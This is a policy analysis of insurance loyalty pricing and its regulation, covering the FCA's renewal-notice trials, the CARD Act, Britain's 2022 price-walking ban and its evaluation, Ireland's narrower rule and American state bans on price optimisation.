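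Neither Amazon nor its executives admitted guilt (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). Amazon said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025), and that the settlement largely matched the sign-up and cancellation processes it had already used for several years (California Insider, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*). That is partly consistent with the FTC's account, in which Amazon dropped two of the disputed checkout designs in 2022 and simplified cancellation in 2023. Both changes came after the FTC began demanding documents from the company in March 2021.

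## What notices and reminders achieve

A disclosure rule is meant to make inattentive customers attentive, while letting the firm keep its pricing model, experiments and profit target. The best evidence on how well disclosure works comes from British insurance renewals and American credit cards.

### How a notice can change prices

A notice can help customers who respond by switching or asking for a discount. It can also help those who ignore it if the insurer can't tell who will respond and lowers its renewal price for everyone.

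Suppose, as in the earlier pricing example, that 90 customers in 100 renew and another £1 would drive one of them away, so the most profitable margin is about £90. A new notice then shows last year's price next to this year's. If the notice makes customers react more strongly to increases, so that every extra £2 drives away three of them, the most profitable margin falls to about £60. But the notice may reassure customers if the increase looks small next to last year's price. If it then takes an extra £2 to drive one customer away, the most profitable margin rises to about £180. An insurer that refits its demand model will detect either change in its renewal data.

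Even a successful notice may help some customers at others' expense. In the two-year example, customers who learned to shop around saved money, but the first-year price rose and everyone else paid more.

### The FCA's trial

*Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (Adams, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised trials that the FCA ran between July 2014 and February 2015 with about 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers. The insurers used a digit of each customer's postcode or policy number to decide whether to send the standard renewal letter or a different version. One version added last year's premium. Others enclosed a glossary or a leaflet about shopping around, or used bullet points or simpler language. One motor insurer also sent some customers a reminder by letter, email or text two weeks after the renewal letter.

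Last year's premium was the only addition that increased switching or negotiating, and it did so only in home insurance. Among customers with combined buildings and contents cover, the share who switched or negotiated rose by 3.2 percentage points, from a starting level that the FCA reports only as a range of 18% to 28%. The effect was 1.2 points for the quarter of customers with the smallest price increases and 4.7 points for the quarter with the largest. Customers with contents cover alone showed no average effect.

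Nothing the motor insurers tried had a statistically significant effect on switching or negotiating. At the firm that sent reminders, average prices hadn't risen, and 47% of customers already switched or negotiated. In a follow-up survey, people who had received a reminder letter were 10.6 percentage points more likely to say they had shopped around. Some probably found they already had a good deal and stayed.

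The notice had the least effect on home insurance customers who had stayed longest. Among people with combined cover, adding last year's premium raised the share who switched or negotiated by 3.6 percentage points at first renewal, but by less than 1 point among those who had renewed nine or more times. Adams and colleagues suggest that this may be because the second group faced smaller price increases. At three home insurers, average premiums rose for about five years and then levelled off, when customers were paying about 70% more than new ones. Someone who has paid the higher price for years sees two similar figures on the notice, and neither shows that a new customer would pay far less. Adams and colleagues considered showing the price for a similar new customer instead, but thought this might be too complicated because insurers change their products.

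### The 2017 rule

From April 2017, the FCA required insurers to show last year's premium on renewal notices and to encourage customers to check their cover and consider shopping around. From the fourth renewal, the notice also had to include a set message saying the customer might find a better price elsewhere. The FCA later estimated that the rule saved consumers £185 million a year (range £39 million to £330 million) and cost about £4 million a year.

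The estimate came from an analysis of 22 million transactions that compared what happened with what would probably have happened without the rule. The results differed between markets.

| Market | Effect of last year's premium in the trial | Renewal prices under the rule | Switching and negotiating under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | More switching and negotiating with combined cover | Lower | Less |
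| Motor | No significant effect | Lower | More |
| Pet | Not tested | Higher | More |

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, pointed out that the effects on switching in home and motor insurance were almost the opposite of those in the trial. A trial of letters can't show how insurers will change their prices once every customer gets the new notice. The FCA thinks home and motor insurers may have expected customers to notice large increases, and so raised prices by less.

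Smaller increases could also explain why fewer home customers switched. The average increase on their notices was £16, but people surveyed said they would need to save £29 to make switching worthwhile. For motor insurance, the figures were £60 and £32. A home customer who saw a £16 increase might decide not to look elsewhere, even if a rival would have charged £100 less.

The FCA was less sure why pet insurance prices rose. It suggested that owners' attachment to their pets might make them less sensitive to price. Owners may also find it hard to switch if their pet already has an illness that a new insurer won't cover.

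In 2018, the first full year of the rule, home and motor customers on high prices still paid £1.2 billion more than the average for their risk. If that figure and the £185 million saving were comparable, the rule would have removed about 13% of the overpayment. This is only a rough guide, because the £185 million includes pet insurance and is relative to what customers would have paid without the rule, while the £1.2 billion compares customers with one another. Still, the rule saved consumers about £46 for every £1 it cost.

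### A fee limit and a notice in the same law

The American Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 limited fees and required a notice. From February 2010, banks could charge a fee for exceeding a credit limit only if the cardholder had opted in, and only once per billing cycle. From August 2010, they could usually charge no more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if the customer had already paid late recently.

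The notice appeared on monthly statements from February 2010. It compared the cost of making only minimum payments with the cost of clearing the balance in 36 months. For example, someone who owes $1,000 at 16.5% interest and pays $20 a month would take about seven years to clear the debt and would pay about $660 in interest. Paying $35 a month would clear it in three years, with about $260 in interest.

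*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, studied 160 million accounts at eight large banks. The law covered consumer cards but exempted the same banks' small-business cards, which had followed similar trends before the law. The study subtracted the change in small-business cards from the change in consumer cards over the same period, to remove the effects of the financial crisis and recovery.

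"Regulating Consumer Financial Products: Evidence from Credit Cards" estimated that the fee limits in the US CARD Act of 2009 saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year. As a share of the average balance, fees fell by 5.3 percentage points for borrowers with low credit scores and by 0.5 points for others. The Act also required bills to show how much interest cardholders would save by repaying their balance in 36 months. This notice raised the share of accounts paying at about that rate by only 0.4 points, from 5.3%, and saved at most $57 million a year in interest. The fee limits saved at least 200 times as much, even though cardholders had been paying nearly twice as much in interest as in fees before the law.

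The notice might have had more effect if more people had seen it. Many banks put it only on the monthly statement, which online customers had to open as a separate file.

More than half of the fall in fees for borrowers with low credit scores came from fees for exceeding a credit limit. These fees dropped as soon as banks needed customers to opt in, months before the law also capped their size. The fee limits therefore worked largely by changing the default, so that cardholders who did nothing no longer incurred the fee.

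Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the lost money through higher interest, other fees or lower credit limits. Their central estimate was that banks recovered none of it, but they could rule out only a recovery of more than 61%. The study covered less than two years after the law took effect, so it may have missed slower changes.

The result may not carry over to insurance. If competition has already pushed a firm's total revenue down to its costs, the firm has to replace lost fees or leave the market. Before the law, cards for people with the lowest credit scores were especially profitable, so banks could absorb some of the loss. British insurers spent much of their renewal profit on first-year discounts, so a limit on renewal prices was more likely to raise prices for new customers.

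### Why notices fall short

Many people don't read notices. In the FCA's trial, over a quarter of the customers surveyed either hadn't read their renewal letter or didn't remember receiving one. Only 19% of the home insurance customers who renewed after getting the standard letter could say, to within 10%, what they had paid the year before. Showing last year's price in the letter could have helped them, but only if they opened it.

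Firms also control how a notice looks. FCA staff scored 620 renewal notices from 31 insurance brands (*Annex 1 to Evaluation Paper 19/1*, 2019). Every brand included the required information from the week the rule took effect. But average scores for presentation ranged from 0 to 85 out of 100, mainly because some layouts drew far more attention to the information than others. One motor brand scored zero throughout because its notices were very unlikely to attract a customer's attention.

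The rest of the letter can also weaken the message. The FCA found in 2019 that some automatic-renewal notices still prominently told customers they needn't do anything if their details hadn't changed. A firm that A/B-tested its letters to improve retention would tend to keep wording like this, and layouts that prompt few customers to act. The FCA's scores don't show whether any insurer did so.

Someone who reads the notice may still put off acting on it. *Procrastination and Competition Failure* (Andre, Heidhues and colleagues, 2026) models customers who can miss out on large savings because they keep delaying a switch. In the model, this delay weakens competition for these customers. British insurers typically send renewal notices about a month before the policy ends, which gives customers time to delay and then forget.

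People who ignore a notice can benefit when others respond to it, but an optimiser can also remove that benefit by charging the two groups different prices. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers who get paper letters and 100 who get emails. In each group, 90 renew and another £1 would drive one away, so the most profitable margin for both is £90. A new notice makes the paper group react more strongly, so that every extra £2 drives away three of them, but the email group ignores it. If the insurer has to charge everyone the same margin, the most profitable one falls to £72, and the email group pays less too. If it can set separate margins, it will cut the paper group's to £60 and leave the email group's at £90. The FCA's evaluation shows that insurers changed their prices after the rule, but not whether they distinguished between customers in this way.

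### Prompts that work better

A notice is more useful when it gives a customer a specific saving to act on. *Is Having an Expert Friend Enough?*, by Genakos, Roumanias and Valletti, studied British mobile phone customers who had signed up to a price-comparison service. The service told them exactly how much they could save by moving to the plan that suited them best. This made customers more likely to switch, although some who could have saved money did not. Everyone in the study had asked for the reminders, so they were probably more attentive than the average customer.

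The timing of a notice can also matter. UNSW BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* describes a trial in which a bank texted customers about expensive credit card transactions, including gambling. Customers who were texted were 5% more likely to make a repayment on the same day. The effect on repaying the full cost of the transaction was smaller, at 1.2% on the same day and 1.5% by the third day.

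A trial of letters to landline customers could help show what kind of information works best. Akesson (2026), in *Encouraging switching in the telecommunications market*, registered the trial in May 2026, although the company had sent the letters in October 2018. It involved 132,636 customers, just over half of whom got no letter. The others got one of four letters:

- a general reminder that better deals might be available
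- the same reminder with reassurance that changing plan was usually easy
- a statement of the customer's average monthly spending
- the price of a specific alternative plan

If inattention is the main obstacle, the general reminder should have a large effect. If the trouble of changing puts people off, the reassurance should increase that effect. The registry entry doesn't yet include results.

Forcing a choice has a much larger effect than most notices. When banks replaced subscribers' payment cards, subscribers had to choose whether to continue, and monthly cancellations quadrupled at the services that Einav and colleagues studied. Italy has banned automatic renewal of third-party motor insurance since 2005, which also forces a choice, but drivers who forget to renew may end up uninsured.

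Disclosure still has advantages over price limits. It costs little and doesn't require a regulator to decide on a fair price. It can also support stronger rules, as in Britain's coming subscription law, which will require reminders as well as easier cancellation. But the FCA recognised in 2019 that extra information might not help people with limited financial skills or high barriers to switching. It later limited renewal prices directly, so that customers would be protected even if they didn't read a letter.

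## What happened when Britain banned price walking

Since 1 January 2022, British home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. The rule doesn't cap premiums, so an insurer can still raise a renewal price by any amount if it would charge an equivalent new customer as much.

### What insurers must do

An insurer makes the comparison on the day it prepares the renewal notice. Under the FCA Handbook's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, it must assume the customer has come through the same channel they first bought the policy through, and it must treat each price comparison website as a separate channel. It must also take account of anything it has learned about the customer's risk, so it can still charge a higher premium to someone who has made two claims, as long as it would charge a new customer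 with the same record that premium too.

Insurers could have got round the rule by giving new customers vouchers instead of lower prices. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) describes an online experiment in which people found it harder to work out a policy's long-term price when it came with cash or something close to it. The FCA therefore told firms to subtract discounts, cashback, vouchers and free months when they calculate the new business price. The calculation leaves out toys, carbon offsets and chances to win back the premium, even though a one-in-five chance of recovering £300 is worth £60 on average.

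The rules let insurers charge renewing customers less than new ones for any reason, so their optimisers can still vary renewal prices. A firm can predict who is about to leave, offer those people a discount, and charge everyone else the full new-customer price. It can also cut the price for people who call to haggle. Inattentive customers miss these discounts, but they pay no more than a new customer would.

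The pricing rule came with other measures. Insurers must let customers stop automatic renewal through at least the channels they could use to buy a policy, so a firm that sells online can no longer insist on a phone call. This renewal rule covers most general insurance, but not pet or private health cover, where someone who let a policy lapse by mistake might lose cover for an existing illness. Firms must check that their products offer fair value, and send the FCA data on what they charge customers according to how long they have been with the firm. Each year, a senior manager must confirm that the firm complies with the pricing rule or explain why they can't. The FCA said it would hold both the firm and that manager to account if it found price walking. In June 2025, it began consulting on abolishing the form that managers fill in.

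### The two-year example under the ban

In the earlier two-year example, each customer costs £200 a year to insure. Competition leads the firm to charge £128 in the first year and £320 at renewal, when 400 attentive customers leave and 600 inattentive ones stay.

Under the ban, a firm that still wants new customers has to charge renewing customers the same price it quotes to new ones. It loses money on everyone if that price is below £200 and loses new customers to rivals if it is above £200, so everyone pays £200 each year.

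| | Two-year cost without the ban | Two-year cost with the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 attentive customers | £328 | £400 | £72 more |
| 600 inattentive customers | £448 | £400 | £48 less |
| Average | £400 | £400 | none |

The ban transfers £28,800 from attentive customers to inattentive ones and leaves the average price unchanged. But the average can fall if firms had been wasting some of their renewal profit. In the version of the example where the firm spent £40 per customer on marketing, customers paid an average of £440 over the two years. If the ban ends that spending and everyone pays £400, attentive customers lose only £32 and inattentive ones gain £88. The FCA expected savings of this kind, as well as stronger competition.

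A firm can also give up on new customers. It could quote everyone £320, lose the 400 attentive customers, and renew the other 600. Its profit would be £72,000, the same as it made on renewals before the ban, and its renewal price would match its new business price.

The FCA tried to prevent this with extra rules for "closed books", which are products that attract few or no new customers. A product normally counts as closed if a year's new sales are no more than 15% of its active policies, or 7.5% if it has been on sale for five years or more. The insurer must then base renewal prices on what new customers pay for the most similar product that it or its group still sells, adjusted for differences in cost. If the firm in the example sold similar cover for £200 under another name, it couldn't renew the 600 at £320.

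However, a product that sells more than 10,000 new policies a year counts as open, whatever its size. An insurer with 500,000 customers on one product could therefore avoid the closed-book rules with annual new sales equal to just over 2% of that number.

### Brand cycling and tiered pricing

In July 2025, the FCA published its evaluation of the ban, written by four of its economists. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies that could reproduce price walking while keeping new and renewal prices equal.

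One is brand cycling. Suppose an insurer owns two brands, Red and Blue. Red charges everyone £128 this year while Blue charges everyone £320, and next year they swap. Neither brand charges a renewing customer more than a new one, but a Red customer who does nothing pays £128 and then £320, as they would have before the ban. Such an abrupt swap would probably break the closed-book rules, because few new customers would join the expensive brand. A slower cycle, in which a brand grows on low prices for several years and then raises them gradually, would be harder to distinguish from an ordinary change of strategy.

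The other is tiered pricing. An insurer renames its existing policy "Silver" and launches a cheaper "Bronze" policy with less cover. New customers comparing prices choose Bronze, while existing customers stay on Silver at the old price. New customers can also buy Silver at that price, so the insurer complies with the ban. Under the FCA Handbook, firms should not move customers at renewal to a more expensive product that is only superficially different, but here existing customers keep the policy they already have.

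Insurers can have innocent reasons for selling a cheaper policy. Chan and colleagues cite data from Go.Compare, a price comparison website, showing that the number of "essentials" car policies, which have fewer features, almost tripled after the ban. Household costs were rising sharply at the time, so some drivers probably wanted less cover for less money. The economists say that whether a product or brand strategy is avoidance depends on the case, and they don't estimate how common avoidance is.

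### Prices before and after the ban

For the evaluation, the FCA collected data on about a tenth of the policies that 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers sold between January 2019 and March 2024. This came to nearly 8 million home records and 12 million motor records. These firms had about 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market in 2022.

Chan and colleagues first compared insurers' markups, meaning the share of the price that exceeds the expected cost of claims. Before the ban, markups in both home and motor insurance rose the longer a customer stayed. Afterwards, they rose much less steeply, though they were still somewhat higher for the average long-standing customer.

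The average prices changed as follows.

| | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | £45.72 more |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | £0.49 less |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | £111.14 more |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | £22.71 more |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers still gained in real terms, because their average price stayed flat while the cost of repairs and most other things rose quickly.

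In motor insurance, new customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban and £109.19 more after it. The FCA counts this as a success because long-standing motor customers are much less risky on average. If a new customer's expected claims cost £400, a long-standing customer's cost £300, and both pay £440, the insurer makes £40 on the first and £140 on the second. The long-standing customer therefore pays a large penalty for staying even though the prices are equal, and a £100 price gap would remove it.

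The markup figures are better evidence than the price gaps because they allow for risk. But they depend on insurers' own estimates of future claims, and several firms changed how they made those estimates during the period. The years before the ban were also unusual because lockdowns kept cars off the road in 2020 and early 2021, and claims and prices fell.

Average prices fell in the first three months of the ban, by 5.9% for motor insurance, 6.6% for combined buildings and contents cover, 7.8% for buildings cover and 12% for contents cover. They later rose, most of all for motor insurance, as parts and labour became more expensive. Simply comparing prices before and after January 2022 therefore can't separate the effect of the ban from that of inflation.

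### Estimating the effect on the average price

The study of American credit card fees could use cards outside the new law as a comparison, but Britain's ban covered every home and motor insurer. Chan and colleagues therefore used a version of the difference-in-differences method, comparing parts of the market where price walking had been heavy with parts where there had been little of it.

Suppose the average price rises by £40 after the ban in a group of policies with a steep loyalty penalty, and by £50 in a group with none. If inflation would have raised both by the same amount, the £10 difference is the effect of the ban.

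The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) explains how the economists did this with real data. They sorted policies into about 15,000 groups, each with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group with enough data, they measured how much the markup rose with each extra year of tenure in 2021, after allowing for the customer's age, postcode area and product. They then fitted this equation to the price of each policy:

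price = G + M + β × W × A + error

G is the group's usual price level, and M is the month's effect on all prices, including general inflation. W is how steeply the group's markup rose with tenure before the ban, with negative values set to zero. A is 0 before January 2022 and 1 afterwards. If β is negative, prices in the groups that had price walked the most fell relative to the rest.

For motor insurance, β was about −247. The economists multiplied this by the fall in average price walking and estimated a saving of £6.63 on the average policy, with a 95% confidence interval of £0.68 to £12.59. The £6.63 is just over 1% of the average motor premium. It implies that W fell by about 0.027, so insurers were adding 2.7 percentage points less to their markups for each year a customer stayed.

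The ban's estimated effect on home insurance prices was not statistically significant. The ban may have had little effect on the average home premium, perhaps because the ten largest firms hold about 80% of that market, compared with 65% in motor insurance, and so face less pressure to compete. Or the effect may have been too small for the method to detect.

Multiplying £6.63 by 27.9 million motor policies gives a saving of about £185 million a year. Over ten years, with later savings discounted by 3.5% a year, the total is £1.6 billion, with a range from £163 million to £3.0 billion. Before the ban, the FCA had forecast savings of £4.2 billion across the two markets, including £2.5 billion in motor. (It had first published a total of £3.7 billion, then found an error in its code, according to its *General insurance pricing practices market study*.) The central motor estimate is about two-thirds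 of the motor forecast, which lies within the estimate's range. The evaluation did not find a saving in home insurance, where the FCA had forecast £1.7 billion.

These totals leave out the transfer between customers. In the two-year example, inattentive customers gain £48 each while the average price doesn't change, so this method would show no effect.

### How firm the motor estimate is

The £6.63 estimate is fragile. It comes from the economists' main analysis, which leaves out the 5% or so of motor records with the most extreme prices. The FCA also tabulates four alternatives, which keep more of the extreme prices, add control variables or measure price walking more simply. All four point to lower motor prices, but none of these full-sample results is statistically significant. The FCA also says that its margins of error may be too narrow, because they don't account for the uncertainty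 in its estimates of each group's price walking. If the margin of error on the £6.63 estimate were 12% wider, the range would include zero.

The comparison could also count a price rise in one part of the market as a saving in another. In the £40 and £50 illustration, suppose that inflation alone would have added £40 to both groups' prices, and that the second group's prices rose by another £10 because its insurers no longer had to compete with rivals' low first-year prices. The method would then show a £10 saving even though the ban had saved nobody money. The FCA acknowledges that insurers may have raised prices where they had price walked less, and that this could bias its results.

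One of the FCA's findings fits this explanation. When it analysed new motor customers separately, it found that their prices had also fallen in the groups that used to price walk the most, relative to other groups. The theory predicts the opposite, because those groups had the biggest introductory discounts to withdraw. The pattern makes more sense if insurers in the other groups raised their new-customer prices.

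The groups also differed in how they sold insurance. Price comparison websites accounted for 42% of sales in the half of the groups that price walked more, but only 5% in the other half. Prices in the two halves had moved together before the ban, which supports comparing them, but they might have diverged after 2021 even without the ban.

Other problems would make the estimate too low. Many insurers told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before January 2022 to be sure of complying on time, so some of the ban's effect may appear in the "before" period.

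### Quality, switching and the cost of complying

Insurers that can no longer raise renewal prices might cut cover instead. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence of this:

- The average claim payment was stable until 2023, after which many claims were still unsettled.
- Cover limits in home insurance rose for most customers, especially long-standing ones.
- The compulsory excess, which is the part of a claim that the customer must pay, rose in motor insurance.
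- The share of policies that included features such as legal services or a hire car hardly changed.

The sample may understate the shift to basic policies, because a quarter of the firms in it didn't sell "essentials" products before 2024. The economists couldn't tell whether quality had improved or declined.

The FCA had no direct measure of the time and trouble of switching, so it looked at how many customers left. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of policies that customers didn't renew with the same firm the following year fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor. Newer customers left slightly more often and long-standing customers slightly less often. The FCA had expected this, since leaving was now easier and staying was no longer so expensive. It concluded that switching now took less time and trouble, but departures are weak evidence of that. Newer customers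 may have left more often because they had lost their introductory discounts, and some people who left didn't buy another policy.

The ban did not make customers more attentive at renewal, and it wasn't meant to. The share of home policies set to renew automatically rose from 54% in the three years before the ban to 70% afterwards, while the share of customers who cancelled automatic renewal rose only from 15% to 17%. More customers therefore depended on the rule to protect them if they ignored a renewal.

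The table compares firms' average reported spending on complying with the whole package to the FCA's forecasts. Small firms are those with up to £500 million a year in home and motor premiums.

| | One-off cost, forecast | One-off cost, reported | Yearly cost, forecast | Yearly cost, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | £2.2m | £5.0m | £0.3m | £0.8m |
| Large firms | £9.4m | £6.3m | £0.7m | £1.2m |

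Firms' cost figures suggest that the package was hardest on small insurers, which spent nearly as much as large ones to set up their systems but had fewer customers to spread the cost over. However, only 11 firms supplied usable figures, and those with high costs may have been more eager to report them.

### Breaches without intent

The FCA followed up when data, managers' statements or customer complaints suggested that an insurer might still be price walking. According to Chan and colleagues, most of the breaches it found were technical errors, such as a system failing to carry a change in someone's details into the price calculation. A few firms had misunderstood the rules. The FCA found no evidence of deliberate avoidance, and the firms put things right for the customers affected.

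Because the rule is based on outcomes, the FCA could act on these errors without proving intent. If a customer's renewal price is £340 and the equivalent new business price is £310, the insurer has broken the rule, whether the extra £30 came from a demand model, a manager's decision or a bug. ASIC has no such rule to rely on in Australia, and its case depends on what the companies' advertisements promised.

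Some of the rules against avoidance still depend on purpose. The FCA Handbook restricts arrangements "designed to" let a firm treat existing customers as new ones, for instance by transferring them to another company in its group. But a firm can also breach the general ban on tenure discrimination through the results of its pricing, for instance if its model produces prices that rise systematically with tenure.

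Average markups can rise with tenure even if an insurer never breaks the rule. Suppose an insurer sells 500 policies through a comparison website, with a £10 profit on each, and 500 through a bank, with a £60 profit on each. At each renewal, 40% of the website customers leave, but 10% of the bank customers do. The average profit per customer is £35 at the start. After four renewals it is about £52, because most of the remaining customers came through the bank. New and renewing customers pay the same within each channel, so the insurer complies with the rule.

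The FCA accepted such explanations from many firms. Under the rule, an insurer may still charge more to people who are unlikely to compare prices, provided it does so from the first year. New bank customers in the example pay the higher price straight away, so they at least have a chance to see it before they join.

### Who gained, and what the critics expected

The evaluation doesn't show which kinds of people gained or lost, because its data cover insurance policies but not policyholders' circumstances. Chan and colleagues point out that the winners could be vulnerable people who had struggled to shop around, or wealthy people who hadn't bothered. The losers could be savvy switchers, or people short of money who had relied on cheap first-year prices.

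Those who commented on the draft rules in 2020 and 2021 had disagreed about this. Many worried about price-sensitive customers, including young drivers and people on low incomes. The FCA accepted that some of them would pay more. It had found that motor customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 and over for more than four, so the ban was likely to shift costs from older to younger drivers. But it argued that many new-customer prices were unsustainably low and that regular switchers didn't always get them anyway.

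Citizens Advice, the charity whose complaint had helped draw attention to loyalty pricing, welcomed the ban. Its policy director, Matthew Upton, said in the BBC's *New home and car insurance rules mean change in prices* that those disadvantaged by the old system tended to be older, on lower incomes or unable to get online. The FCA's earlier finding that lower-income customers paid higher margins for combined home cover supports his point about income. The ban may therefore affect poorer people differently in the two markets, with gains in home insurance and losses among young drivers.

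Most of those who commented on the ban itself supported it, but some said it would weaken competition, because people would shop around less if new-customer prices rose. Others expected insurers to reduce cover or charge more for extras. Some firms said they might temporarily stop taking new customers or leave the market if they had to make the changes too quickly. A few thought the ban was too weak and wanted a cap on premium increases, which the FCA rejected.

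The critics were right that new customers would pay more, although inflation accounts for some of the increase in the table. Their prediction about competition looks less accurate so far, since customers left their insurers at about the same overall rate as before, and comparison websites' share of sales rose from 35% to 39% in home insurance and from 60% to 66% in motor. The evidence on cover is too mixed to settle the argument about quality.

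### Ireland's narrower ban

Ireland banned price walking six months after Britain but still lets insurers offer new customers introductory discounts. Since 1 July 2022, Irish home and motor insurers may not charge a customer at their second or later renewal more than they would charge an equivalent customer at their first.

The Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates insurers there, studied 11 firms and almost 11 million policy records for its *Review of Differential Pricing in the Private Car and Home Insurance Markets* (2021). The review reports that customers who had stayed with an insurer for nine years or more paid 14% more for car insurance and 32% more for home insurance than equivalent customers renewing for the first time. The bank proposed keeping new-customer discounts so that people could still save by switching.

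The Irish rule would change nothing in the two-year example, because each customer renews only once. The firm could still charge £128 and then £320. The rule matters when customers stay longer, because it stops the firm from charging more at later renewals than at the first.

How well this protects long-standing customers depends on how many others are renewing for the first time. In the earlier renewal-pricing example, the insurer charged first-time renewers £315 and eighth-year customers £345, and expected to make a total of £139.40 from one of each. Under the Irish rule, it can't charge the eighth-year customer more. It would expect to make £113.75 if it charged both £315, and £134.90 if it charged both £345, so it would raise the first-time renewer's price to £345. It would earn more by charging everyone £315 only if it had at least about six first-time renewers for every eighth-year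 customer.

Britain's rule puts more downward pressure on renewal prices than Ireland's because it ties them to the price for new customers, who are usually comparing quotes when they buy. Ireland's rule ties them to the price for people who have already let a policy renew once, some of whom have stopped comparing quotes. But Irish customers who keep shopping around can still get a cheap first year.

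The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* (2023) examined data from the same insurers after the ban. It found that customers on their second or later renewal paid no more than the equivalent first renewal price, and firms still offered discounts to new customers. The bank concluded that the loyalty penalty had ended without unintended consequences and that no further pricing measures were needed.

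However, the bank's definition counts a loyalty penalty only from the second renewal, so an insurer could raise everyone's price steeply at the first renewal, hold it there, and still pass the same test. The finding that firms comply also doesn't show whether Irish customers pay less on average, or whether first-time renewers now pay more to make up for what insurers have lost on everyone else.

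## Rules on data, purpose and fair value

Britain's renewal-price ban limits what insurers can charge at renewal. Regulators can instead forbid insurers from using certain data or pricing for certain reasons, as many American states do, or require prices to be fair, as Britain's Consumer Duty does. Neither approach depends on what a firm has advertised, whereas ASIC's case against the IAG subsidiaries does.

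### American bans on price optimisation

American states have long had laws against "unfairly discriminatory" insurance rates. Around 2014, state regulators began issuing bulletins, or notices of how they interpret the law, warning insurers that price optimisation breaks these laws. Insurance Journal (2015) listed Maryland, Ohio, California, Florida, Indiana and Pennsylvania among the states that had formally prohibited the practice by August 2015. Others have followed, most recently Texas in September 2026.

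Some regulators define price optimisation by its purpose. California's commissioner described it as setting rates based on a customer's willingness to pay more than others. His example, in Insurance Journal (2015), was an insurer that charges someone more because people in their area are less likely to compare prices. Missouri's example, in Insurance Journal (2016), was an insurer that justifies a second increase because the customer didn't complain or cancel after the first.

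Maryland's definition of price optimization covers almost any variation in premiums based on factors other than the risk of loss, according to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026). The Indiana Department of Insurance's *Price Optimization* (2015) covers both predicting who will accept higher rates and using factors unrelated to risk.

Texas has added a test based on results. *Texas Price Optimization Is Unfairly Discriminatory* (Sugrim, 2026) reports that the state's insurance department acknowledges there is no universally accepted definition, but considers it unfair to charge two people with the same risk profile different premiums. Read literally, this test is stricter than the British rule, which lets prices differ between sales channels.

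States check for price optimisation mainly by asking insurers about it. Many insurers must file their rates with the state. Maine's regulator told insurers with pending filings to disclose any use of the practice, and warned that it might discipline firms that hid it. Vermont requires every filing for personal insurance to state whether the company uses factors unrelated to risk, such as price elasticity, to help set the final premium (Insurance Journal, 2015). These checks work best when insurers are candid. For example, Maryland could reject Allstate's 2013 plan because the company had described its retention model in the filing.

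Regulators also find it hard to ask insurers the right questions. When the national association of state regulators drafted a standard form for detecting price optimisation, the American Academy of Actuaries objected that insurers would have to answer yes to one part whenever they had considered outside data, even an engineering report. If nearly every insurer answers yes, the regulator learns little about which ones charge loyal customers more.

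There is little evidence of what the bans have achieved, and no evaluation like the FCA's appears to have measured whether loyal customers in these states now pay less. Michigan's regulator warned insurers about the practice in 2024 (PropertyCasualty360's *Michigan Warns Price Optimization Is Not Permitted*, 2024), and Texas did so two years later. Some insurers may have continued it despite the bans, or officials may only have wanted to remind them of the rules. The Texas bulletin followed an order from Governor Greg Abbott to make property insurance more affordable. He said that average homeowners' premiums had risen 79% in six years and that price optimisation raised costs for loyal customers (WTAW's *Texas Department of Insurance Reminds Insurers That Texas Prohibits Discriminatory Rates*), but he didn't say how much of the increase it had caused.

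### Why deleting tenure changes little

In the earlier renewal-pricing example, an insurer raised prices by 5% for first-year customers and 15% for eighth-year customers. Suppose it has 500 customers in each group, and a regulator makes it delete tenure from its demand model. The model still includes age, payment method and number of policies. Of the eighth-year customers, 450 are over 60, pay by direct debit and hold a second policy, compared with 50 of the first-year customers.

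| | First-year customers | Eighth-year customers | Expected profit per customer, 5% rise | Expected profit per customer, 15% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the description | 50 | 450 | £60.78 | £83.41 |
| Don't fit it | 450 | 50 | £52.98 | £51.49 |

With tenure deleted, the optimiser will raise prices by 15% for people who fit the description and by 5% for everyone else. Eighth-year customers will then get an average increase of 14% instead of 15%, and first-year customers will get 6% instead of 5%, so the gap between them shrinks by only a fifth, from 10 percentage points to 8.

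The regulator could ban the other three variables too, but insurers may need them to estimate claims. According to the FCA's *Premium Finance Market Study Final Report* (2026), British insurers disagree about payment method. Some told the FCA that people who pay monthly claim more often and for larger amounts, which could add 10% to the cost of insuring them. Others said that payment method wasn't relevant to risk. A regulator would have to settle that question before it could treat payment method as only a proxy for loyalty.

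A purpose-based ban covers any variable that an insurer uses to predict who will accept a price increase, so the insurer can't avoid the ban by switching variables. But the regulator then has to work out why the insurer set a particular price. Suppose the claims data for several groups of drivers would support any estimate from £240 to £260. An insurer could choose £260 for groups that rarely compare prices and £240 for groups that often do. Each estimate is defensible on its own, so the regulator would need to compare many groups or find an internal document that reveals the insurer's reasons.

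### The fair value test

The Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023, requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its price and value rules require the price a customer pays to be reasonable compared with the overall benefits. Each firm must show this in a written fair value assessment, keep monitoring the product, and change it if it falls short.

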